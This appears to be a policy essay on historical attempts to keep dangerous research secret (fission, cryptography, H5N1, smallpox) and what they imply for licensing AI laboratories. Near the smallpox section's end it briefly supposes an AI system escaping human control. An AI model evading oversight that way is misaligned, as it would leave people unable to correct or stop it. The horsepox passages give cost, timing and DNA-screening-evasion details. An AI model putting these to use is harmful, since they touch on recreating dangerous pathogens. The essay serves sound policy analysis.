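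Germany had a capable government with every reason to find out about Bletchley, but it failed to, partly because research alone could not reveal the secret. German cryptographers could work out that someone might break Enigma, and some worried about it, but they could not deduce that the British had broken it. The British also hid the effects of what they knew. Before attacking a convoy that a decrypted message had revealed, they often sent an aircraft to fly over it so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found it.

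The 1970 panel allowed for such cases and wanted strict, sometimes lengthy secrecy for war plans, intelligence sources and the weaknesses of weapons in use. An algorithmic insight is more like the principle of the hydrogen bomb, because it works for anyone who finds it. But a licensed laboratory would also have some secrets like Bletchley's, such as how its guards and networks operate, and could expect to keep those longer.

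Bletchley's long secrecy also had a drawback, because its veterans could not cite their wartime work to support new projects. Its engineers had built Colossus, a large electronic machine for breaking another German cipher, which was running by early 1944. After the war the government had most of the machines dismantled. Tommy Flowers, who had designed Colossus, reportedly failed to get a bank loan for a similar machine because the bank doubted that it would work, and he could not say that he had already built one. Other veterans took what they had learned to Manchester and helped build a computer there by 1948, but they could not explain why they were confident.

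### What patent secrecy did to later inventions

The best measurement of the cost comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered about 11,200 patent applications into secrecy, roughly one in 25. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) traced what happened to them. Wartime records identified 8,475 of the applications, and 6,353 of those had become patents by 1979. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after the war.

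Gross measured an invention's influence by whether later patents cited it. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and open patents would mislead. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions stayed secret. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. For each year, he compared secret patents with patents in the same technical field that officials had reviewed and left open, then checked whether the gap in citations changed as the time in secrecy got shorter.

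The effect appeared among companies that had no wartime research contract with the government. Their secret patents from 1940 were about 6 percentage points less likely than the comparison patents ever to receive a citation. Those from 1945 were about 6 points more likely, as expected if officials had picked the better inventions to keep secret. A longer time in secrecy reduced citations from patents filed three or four years later, but the difference then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people permanently forget the originals.

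Companies also changed direction. Those with a larger share of their wartime applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field. The estimates imply that a company with all of its applications in a field under orders was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than one with almost none. The difference was 67 points for small companies. Some companies may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross thinks large companies could have done that more easily, and the orders affected them less.

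He also found that the orders seem to have worked. New technical words from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents and in books until 1945, when their use jumped. This shows that the public did not get the information, but not whether a foreign spy did.

Gross counts the missing inventions as a loss, but a general prohibition would aim to prevent outsiders from building on the forbidden work. The concern would be a similar loss inside the licensed laboratories, and on this the study is fairly encouraging. Gross found no detectable loss for companies with government research contracts. These companies could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, but they also had a guaranteed customer, so the sharing may not explain the result.

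### The price of compartmentalization

The scientists at Los Alamos wanted a regular colloquium where the whole scientific staff could discuss the laboratory's problems. Groves objected because it would show the entire project to people who each needed to know only part of it. Oppenheimer insisted, and Groves reluctantly gave way. The physicist Edward Condon had already resigned as Oppenheimer's deputy. He left in the spring of 1943, after about six weeks, and gave compartmentalization as a main reason.

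Open discussion, which the scientists had said they needed, probably helped when the laboratory's first plan for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944. Ord thinks it was lucky that the Americans had already considered another method. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist at the laboratory, had begun to argue for it during the introductory lectures in April 1943. He might have thought of it in a closed laboratory too, but fewer people would have heard him. The same openness later helped Fuchs, so Groves had been right about the risk.

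Secrecy could also endanger workers. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that his colleague Emilio Segrè had visited Oak Ridge and found workers storing and moving enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction and release deadly radiation. The officers in charge knew roughly how much a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. Nobody had told them that uranium dissolved in water is dangerous in much smaller quantities. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain. If the officers hesitated, Oppenheimer told him, he should say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew how the material behaved. The officers agreed, and engineers changed the plant.

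Feynman told the story to entertain an audience some thirty years later, so the details may have improved with time. Quist also reports that compartmentalization "allegedly" nearly caused such an accident at one of the Oak Ridge plants, but his information may come from the same story. The danger was real. In 1958 enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at that plant and started a chain reaction, which exposed eight workers to radiation. All eight survived, and secrecy did not cause the accident.

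Groves's defenders can reply that the project produced two kinds of bomb within three years of his appointment, under rules its scientists constantly complained about. Groves also thought compartmentalization kept people at their own tasks when many would have liked to work on more interesting problems. Quist thinks this may have been one of its purposes, though he notes that the policy significantly delayed the work at least once.

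The wartime project's success proves that a large research project can survive strict secrecy. It can't show whether the bomb would have come sooner with less secrecy, and Groves had relaxed the rules at Los Alamos, which had the hardest scientific problems. The Defense Science Board pointed out in 1970 that most of the country's best scientists had worked full time on secret research during the war, so even a closed group could draw on a wide range of talent. By 1970 the secret laboratories were finding it harder to recruit brilliant people, and one panel member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade.

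## Can scientists outside secret programs be brought to withhold results?

Classification mainly binds people who work for the government or handle its secrets. Most university scientists do neither, and they depend on publishing for jobs, grants and credit. But they have occasionally been asked to withhold results voluntarily, as nuclear physicists were in 1939, cryptographers in the late 1970s and influenza researchers in 2011.

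### Szilard's appeal

Leo Szilard began worrying about publication soon after he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction was physically unworkable and suspected Szilard of wanting to make money from his patent.

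After the news of fission in January 1939, physicists urgently needed to know whether a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, the particles that could split other atoms. Szilard was by then in New York, where Enrico Fermi was working on the problem at Columbia University. When Szilard raised the idea of secrecy, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a chain reaction as a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work.

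On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was about to start the same experiment. He said he might send a cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own fission work but not secrecy. No cable came, so in mid-March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to delay publication, and he reluctantly went along with the majority. When Fermi saw the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.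 He also expected silence to put pressure on Joliot, since the Americans could read Joliot's results without showing him theirs.

On March 31 Szilard's allies cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, another American group promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted it would work.

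Joliot refused because he believed in open science and his group thought a bomb was many years away. The French doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If someone else published first, the French might lose the money to develop nuclear power. They also expected the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, blamed the refusal on a single letter that an American group had sent to the *Physical Review* before joining the agreement. The letter described a harmless side effect of fission, but a press service had confused it with the French discovery, so it looked to the French as if the Americans were already publishing.

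The Columbia physicists released their papers after a few weeks. On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper led a British physicist to warn his government and three German scientists to write to theirs. Ord notes that German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the paper appeared.

Weart thinks Szilard came "within an inch of success." But even if Joliot had agreed to keep silent, German scientists had discovered fission and had good reason to look for the neutrons. Few laboratories could have made the measurement, so silence might have gained some months, though probably not years.

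### Breit's committee and the graphite measurement

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee for a rule on withholding results, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his doctoral thesis. He realized that this was a lot to ask of people at the start of their careers, and suggested that the government supplement their salaries to compensate them.

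In May 1940, Leo Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. But in June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published their discovery of neptunium, which revealed part of the same route. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a formal review of papers before publication.

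Breit chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, a private scientific body. He asked journal editors to send the subcommittee papers on fission before printing them. The reviewers approved harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones only to a small group. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates so that nobody would lose credit for being first, and with an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

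Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, without legal authority. Just after the French army collapsed, the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis." The committee kept control until official secrecy replaced it, although the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov later realized from the absence of papers that the United States had a secret project.

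One result Szilard fought to withhold was a measurement of how much carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, the senior physicist the Columbia group had asked to decide, took Szilard's side.

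German physicists mismeasured graphite and rejected it in favor of heavy water, which was so scarce that they never had enough. Weart argues that Fermi's figure for graphite could have led them to a different approach and might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

There are good reasons to doubt that Fermi's silence about graphite mattered much to the German program. Ord reports that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would have been harder to overlook, but the Germans might have trusted their own measurement anyway. The historian Mark Walker also argues that German army officials learned that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and still chose heavy water because pure enough graphite would have cost too much. If he is right, the Germans knew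 more about their mistake than Ord thinks, and Fermi's silence made little difference. At most, it denied them one chance to correct their own error. It may also have prolonged the same mistake in Britain, an ally.

### Cryptographers and the NSA

Szilard was asking his own colleagues, but the pressure on cryptographers in the 1970s came from an intelligence agency. In 1977, when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was planning a symposium on new encryption methods, one of its members, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn that the speakers might be breaking the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the institute went ahead with the symposium, and faculty advisers presented some of their students' papers so that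 the universities would back them legally.

Admiral Bobby Inman, who directed the NSA, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. But the Patent Office then imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler that three Seattle engineers planned to sell. It lifted both in 1978 after public protests.

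The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. The National Science Foundation, which funded university research, let the NSA review proposals on cryptography but would not accept objections without reasons. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two inventors of the best-known public-key cipher, and suggested that they talk to the NSA about funding. The foundation gave both men grants anyway. Adleman had to report any result that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same wording and negotiated different terms. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

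Inman had argued in public for some limits on open research, and in 1980 the American Council on Education brought together mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer to look for a compromise. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because the academics had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. An author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a panel of five, but did not have to follow the panel's advice either. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

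By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found problems in only two, which it settled with the authors. The low number is hard to interpret because authors who expected an objection could choose not to submit their papers. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get into print, since journals were reviewing manuscripts at the same time as it was.

Wallerstein thought the arrangement would be difficult to copy. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject well enough to judge the papers.

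The review seems to have faded away without a formal end. The field grew, more of its authors lived abroad or worked for companies, and nobody could penalize those who ignored the NSA. In 1989 Xerox sent the agency a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle and agreed to the agency's request not to publish it. Someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who was able to defeat the agreement on his own by posting the paper on the internet.

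### Classify it or leave it alone

Inman suggested in January 1982 that other sensitive fields adopt voluntary review, and warned that Congress might otherwise impose something harsher. Universities were also quarreling with the government over export rules. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials had applied the rules even to papers presented at open scientific meetings in the United States, because foreigners might hear them.

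The Academies set up a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, and it reported later that year. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but found that open university research accounted for very little of it. It recommended leaving most research unrestricted and classifying what had to be secret. It allowed limited restrictions on research in a small gray area if the technology was moving quickly toward use, had clear military applications, would soon help the Soviet military, and was available only from the United States or from friendly countries with equally good controls.

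President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, of September 1985, set a simpler rule for fundamental research, which it defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security required control over such research at universities and laboratories with federal funding, the government was to classify it. Otherwise the government could not restrict it, except where a statute such as the Atomic Energy Act already did. This largely ruled out a middle category of unclassified research that officials could still ask scientists to withhold.

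The directive still appears to be in force. The White House reaffirmed it in 2001, and the Pentagon instructed its offices to follow it in 2010. In 2026 the renamed Department of War still treats fundamental research as a separate category, but it scrutinizes the people doing it. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026) describes how officials must check proposals for foreign influence before funding them. The department also ordered some universities to audit their foreign collaborations and end problematic ones, with reports due by August 31. A university can therefore be free to publish a result but not to work on it with a particular foreign colleague.

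### The bird flu papers

By 2011, two groups had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both. H5N1 rarely passed between people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

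Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Qualified scientists and health officials would get those details privately. The board had never made such a request before and could not enforce it. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta.

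In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. It lasted about a year, but it applied to new work and did not settle what to do with the two papers.

The dispute was partly about whether the results were dangerous. Supporters of publication argued that health officials could use them to recognize threatening changes in wild viruses. They also said the death rate looked higher than it was because doctors missed mild infections. Opponents thought the papers could help someone start a pandemic. In February the World Health Organization brought together a group, mostly flu researchers and health officials, that favored full publication after a delay. The group saw no practical way to decide quickly who should receive the missing details.

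The advisory board reversed itself in March, after both teams had revised their papers and Fouchier had explained that the ferrets infected through the air did not die. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export license before he sent his final version abroad. Both papers were out by the end of June, including the details the board had wanted removed. The board's request had delayed them by about six months.

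### Moving the decision to the start

US policy then turned to which experiments should be done. Rules issued in 2012 and 2014 required funders and universities to check work on listed pathogens for dual-use results, which are findings that could serve both protective and harmful purposes. From 2014 to 2017 the government paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It ended the pause when it issued guidance on reviewing proposals before funding them.

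A 2024 policy combined and extended these rules, but it never took full effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), it was due to start on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for new rules within 120 days.

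*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) took more than fourteen months to arrive. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily, if serious harm to society could result, including harm from information alone. An independent federal body must review work that might have such an outcome before an agency can fund it. Scientists who unexpectedly get a prohibited result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

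By contrast, the policy leaves publication mainly to the journals. It suggests that editors consider stricter review of potentially dangerous papers, and asks authors to describe their precautions if a journal requests this. Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy and concludes that it prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology worries that the policy could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* in Healthcare Purchasing News. Both could be right, since the same experiment may help a health agency and an attacker.

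In early October 2026 the policy was not yet fully in operation. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency issues its own requirements. Agencies have until mid-October to set up the review body. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH is working to the earlier deadline, in mid-November.

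The ban also covers only federally funded work. The policy states that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation, and it can only encourage other countries to follow. A foreign laboratory with its own funds could still do the experiment and publish the results.

### When restraint held

Breit's committee kept its results back much more successfully than the other attempts.

| Attempt | Who could publish | Did they agree on the danger? | When did review come? | How long did it hold? |
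| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, spring 1939 | Two main groups | No | After the experiments | A few weeks |
| Fission, from June 1940 | Several American laboratories | Largely, after France's defeat | Before printing | Until official secrecy took over |
| Cryptography, 1980s | A few dozen researchers at first | No | On submission to a journal | Some years, for those who took part |
| H5N1 influenza, 2011–2012 | Two groups | No | After the papers were written | About six months |

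Results are easier to withhold when few groups have them, because a single refusal can be enough to release them. If each group independently has a 90 percent chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent for two groups and about 4 percent for thirty. The decisions are not really independent, though, because doubts about one group can spread to the rest. In 1939, an attempt involving only two groups failed when Joliot refused, partly because he expected others to publish.

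Agreement on the danger seems to have mattered more than the number of groups. Szilard made much the same argument in 1939 and 1940, but the German victories made it far more persuasive in 1940. Cryptographers and flu researchers experienced no comparable shock, and many of them thought openness made the public safer.

Scientists give up less when a reviewer stops a project before it starts, because there is no finished result to hide. By the time someone has written a paper, students and colleagues know the result and a career may depend on it. But nobody can foresee every result, as the Berkeley physicists showed with neptunium, so early review also needs a duty to stop and report, like the one in the 2026 policy.

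Scientists also withhold results more readily when no rival can gain by publishing first. Breit could protect an author's claim to a discovery, and the war had already stopped publication by the British, French and German laboratories most likely to get ahead. Under a general prohibition on AI, a licensing authority could review projects before they began and employ the researchers whose work it kept secret. It would have less to offer scientists outside the licensed laboratories, who could come across a forbidden method by accident while doing permitted research. If they expected a competitor to publish it within months, they would be in much the same position as Joliot.

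## Did confining smallpox research to two laboratories contain its results?

Since the 1980s the World Health Organization (WHO) has authorized only two laboratories to keep live variola, the virus that causes smallpox. This restriction is one of the closest precedents for licensing AI laboratories. It has contained the virus itself fairly well, but the authorized laboratories and their partners published the virus's complete genetic sequence in the 1990s, when hardly anyone thought a reader could use it to make the virus.

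### How two laboratories came to hold the virus

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. Dozens of laboratories had variola, the virus that causes smallpox, in their freezers at the time, and WHO was asking them to destroy it or send it to an approved site. The request became more urgent in 1978, when Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox after working in a building in Birmingham, England, that housed a variola laboratory. By 1984 only two stocks officially remained, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at an institute in Moscow. Russia moved the Moscow stock to VECTOR, a state research center in Siberia, in 1994.

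WHO had to rely on laboratories to report what they held, and some did not know. *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) recounts how workers in a Maryland laboratory found six forgotten vials from the 1950s in 2014. An authorized holder could also cheat. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, said after he moved to the United States that the program had developed smallpox as a weapon while Moscow was an approved site.

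### What the research is for

In 1996 WHO's member states decided to destroy both stocks of the virus in June 1999. They then postponed the destruction so that the two laboratories could finish essential research, and WHO set up a committee to oversee that research. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee oversees all work with the live virus, the sequencing of its genome, the distribution of its DNA and inspections of the two sites. Its members come from every WHO region.

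CDC and VECTOR propose projects, and a scientific subcommittee reviews them. WHO reported that for 2013–2014 the subcommittee approved extensions of existing work but not the one new proposal. The research must benefit public health, and the laboratories must make the resulting tests, vaccines and drugs available to WHO's members. The research has helped produce tecovirimat, a drug the United States approved in 2018, and a Russian drug called NIOCH-14. WHO dates the Russian approval to 2022, but WAM's *Russia registers new locally developed smallpox drug Neokh-14* (2026) describes what seems to be the same drug as newly registered in September 2026.

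Scientists disagree about whether this work still requires live virus. A 2010 review for WHO found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) still treats research with live variola as necessary for better tests, vaccines and drugs. The committee has advised keeping the virus, and WHO's members endorsed that advice in 2024. They plan to review the question by 2029.

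As of June 2026, the latest meeting report WHO had listed was for November 2024. At that meeting, the committee reviewed proposals for mRNA vaccines and recommended using as little live virus as possible to develop rapid tests. WHO inspectors visited VECTOR in November 2025 and CDC the following spring. At CDC they found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026).

### Why scientists published the genome

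The sequencing began as part of the plan to destroy the virus. In 1990 the US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, told WHO's members that the United States would destroy its stock once it had sequenced the genome, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. The sequence would preserve a record of the virus for science and help laboratories identify smallpox if it came back. A WHO committee recommended sequencing selected strains, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999). American and Russian groups published the first complete genomes between 1993 and 1995.

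Variola's genome is about 186,000 letters long, and nobody could then make a piece of DNA nearly that long from chemicals. Experts had also concluded in 1979 that the virus's DNA was not infectious by itself. WHO rules from 1994 allowed only CDC and VECTOR to store and distribute copied fragments of the physical DNA, and required them to keep a register, but anyone could read the order of its letters in a journal.

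In 2001 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, joined WHO's smallpox committee. He told Kushner, in *A Pox on Us All*, that many members hoped to declare the research finished and have the stocks destroyed. The next year, scientists in New York State announced that they had made poliovirus from its published sequence. Variola's genome is about 25 times as long as polio's, but DNA was getting cheaper to make and easier to buy.

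By 2015 more than 45 variola genomes were public. *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (WHO, 2015) concluded that the virus could now be recreated, so destroying the stocks would no longer eliminate it permanently. Members of the group pointed out that the decision to keep the stocks after 1980 had led to the published sequences.

By then the sequence had become an argument for keeping the virus. In 2014 Inger Damon of CDC and two colleagues wrote that more vaccine research was needed because someone might recreate smallpox, according to The Scientist. Damon was not a neutral judge, since CDC held one of the stocks, but WHO's advisers, most of whom worked elsewhere, agreed with her about the danger.

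A published result can become dangerous years later as the cost of using it falls. Suppose using it would cost *C* dollars now, the cost halves every *h* years, and the people most likely to misuse it can spend *B* dollars. They cannot afford to use it for another *h* × log₂(*C*/*B*) years. With invented figures of $10 million for *C*, $100,000 for *B* and two years for *h*, the delay is about 13 years. A reviewer who considered only what was possible at the time of publication would approve the paper, and nothing would go wrong for more than a decade. The calculation leaves out skill, which may spread more slowly than the price falls.

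### Rules without penalties

In 2004 WHO's committee referred proposals on sharing variola DNA to other WHO bodies for a decision. The proposals would have let laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to 20 percent of the genome, according to Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox*. WHO later limited every laboratory other than CDC and VECTOR to holding 20 percent of the genome. Its recommendations also forbid anyone to synthesize the whole genome. WHO updated the recommendations after the 2015 meetings, according to its *Preparedness in the event of a smallpox outbreak* (2017).

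WHO cannot punish anyone who ignores these recommendations. Its 2015 advisers doubted that any country had passed laws based on them, and thought many laboratory workers had never heard of them. National laws can still apply, but only in countries that have passed them. In the United States, making or possessing variola without authorization has been a federal crime since 2004, with a minimum sentence of 25 years.

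The main practical control is now at the companies that make DNA to order, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The scientists who briefed WHO's advisers in 2015 suggested guidance for such screening. Many large suppliers already screened voluntarily, but a buyer could look for one that did not.

In 2024 the US government drew up rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. A May 2025 executive order suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory. In October 2025 Microsoft scientists and their colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed many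 of them. Updates by the software's suppliers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### The horsepox synthesis

In 2016, Evans and his colleague Ryan Noyce made horsepox, a relative of variola, from its published sequence. Scientists believed horsepox was extinct in nature, and it is not known to make people ill. Tonix, an American drug company, sponsored the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. The genome is about 212,000 letters long, and the team bought the DNA from a commercial supplier for about $100,000, or less than 50 cents a letter. The work took six months, according to Berger (2024).

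Evans's team told WHO's committee about the result that year. WHO noted in its report of the meeting that the work had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time. Tonix announced the result in March 2017, and the journal *PLoS One* published the paper in January 2018.

Critics thought the experiment was unnecessary because safe and effective smallpox vaccines already existed. The paper also explained how the team had solved problems that anyone trying to make variola would face, which could save them time. According to the Harvard Chan School, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch worried more that the publicity might give the idea to people who had never thought of it.

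In an NPR interview published by Michigan Public (2018), Seth Lederman of Tonix said that the team had followed all the Canadian regulations. He also said that success had seemed so unlikely that "maybe we didn't spend as much time as you might think" on the implications. His main justification was that nobody seemed to have a natural sample of horsepox for vaccine research, but the CDC apparently had one.

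DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017) were less worried than the critics. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, they argued that making such a virus was technically difficult and would remain so after publication, which would rule out some people who might want to misuse it. This argument seems right for beginners, since Evans had worked on this family of viruses for decades. It is less reassuring about trained virologists, who already have most of the skill and could use Evans's paper to learn the rest. According to NEWS.am, the biodefense expert Gregory Koblentz likewise told a reporter that not every laboratory could make such a virus tomorrow, but that more would learn to over time.

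The experiment broke no WHO rule because the recommendations covered variola, not horsepox, although much of what Evans's team learned applied to both viruses. A second synthesis of a smallpox relative drew far less attention (*A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020).

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI result could become more dangerous after publication in the same way. A licensed laboratory might publish a training method that needs far more computing power than any outsider has, but outsiders could become able to use it as chips improve and other algorithms reduce the computation required. The laboratory could not withdraw the method. Reviewers would therefore have to predict what readers could do with a result in ten or twenty years, and they would often be wrong. Once a result was published, the remaining protection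 would be control over chips, much as smallpox control now depends partly on DNA suppliers.

The horsepox work showed that permitted research can also reveal how to do something forbidden. AI research permitted outside the licensed laboratories could do the same.

The comparison with AI is weaker on independent rediscovery, because outsiders needed a sample of the smallpox virus to sequence its genome, and the two authorized laboratories had nearly all the samples. In 2016 scientists reconstructed a variola genome from the remains of a child who died in Lithuania in the 17th century. So if the authorized laboratories had kept their sequences secret, they might have delayed outsiders by about twenty years. An AI laboratory probably could not keep a method secret that long, because outsiders could find it through their own experiments.

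A genome is also a complete description of one virus, which makes it more like a set of model weights than an algorithmic insight. The smallpox sequence was harmless at first because nobody could make a virus from it. But the chips that run AI models already exist, so model weights could be dangerous as soon as they leaked.

Defenses against smallpox also existed before anyone published the genome. In 2015 WHO estimated that the world had about 700 million doses of vaccine. That was too few for everyone, but health workers could contain an outbreak by vaccinating patients' contacts. Nobody has a comparable defense against an AI system that escapes human control.

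Finally, very few people have any use for live variola. WHO could persuade dozens of laboratories to give it up partly because the disease was gone and the virus had no commercial value. A general prohibition on AI research would require companies and governments to give up a technology they expect to make them richer and more powerful, so they would have much stronger reasons to keep working on it in secret.

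## How fast do AI techniques spread from the companies that develop them?

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The paper explained how OpenAI had trained the model, but the company kept the weights private and let outsiders use GPT-3 only through its online service. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier followed what happened next through case studies of nine models, including GPT-3.

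### GPT-3 and the models that followed

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of GPT-3's publication. It did not reveal this model, Gopher, until it published a paper a year later, in December 2021. Meta was the first to copy GPT-3 deliberately and share the result, 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Its copy, OPT-175B, was released in May 2022 and scored about 2 percent worse than GPT-3 on average. Only researchers whom Meta approved could download the weights.

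Most groups made their own changes to published methods and ended up with something similar to GPT-3, rather than trying to copy it exactly. Cottier calls this incremental research. He left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part. Spying would have revealed little more, since the developers in all his cases published the main details of how they designed and trained their models.

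The biggest obstacle to copying GPT-3 was computing power, followed by expertise. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including early experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent only about $6 million on its copy two years later, partly because chips had improved. More money could also make up for less expertise. He thinks only the top three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3 on a computing budget of about $2 million. A team of about four people with a combined two years' experience with large models could have done it with $10 million, because the larger budget would have covered more mistakes.

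Published details gave developers copying GPT-3 only modest savings. Cottier estimates that knowing the model's exact training settings was worth about 8 percent of the computing cost of a copy. He thinks the lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI, an independent research collective with far fewer resources, by about two months.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they had not realized how useful such a model would be, or how predictably it would improve as it got larger. They learned this from GPT-3, much as governments learned from Hiroshima that a bomb was feasible. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another group would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a likely range of 1 to 18 months. Many of his figures are educated guesses based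 on a few cases, and he did most of the research in 2022. His ranking of the obstacles is probably more reliable than any single figure.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI revealed much less about its first reasoning model, o1, which it announced in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described in general terms how OpenAI had trained the model. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat what earns a reward. This improved the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. An earlier OpenAI model had averaged 12 percent on a difficult mathematics contest for high school students, and o1 averaged 74 percent. Charts showed the score rising steadily with more training and with more time to think.

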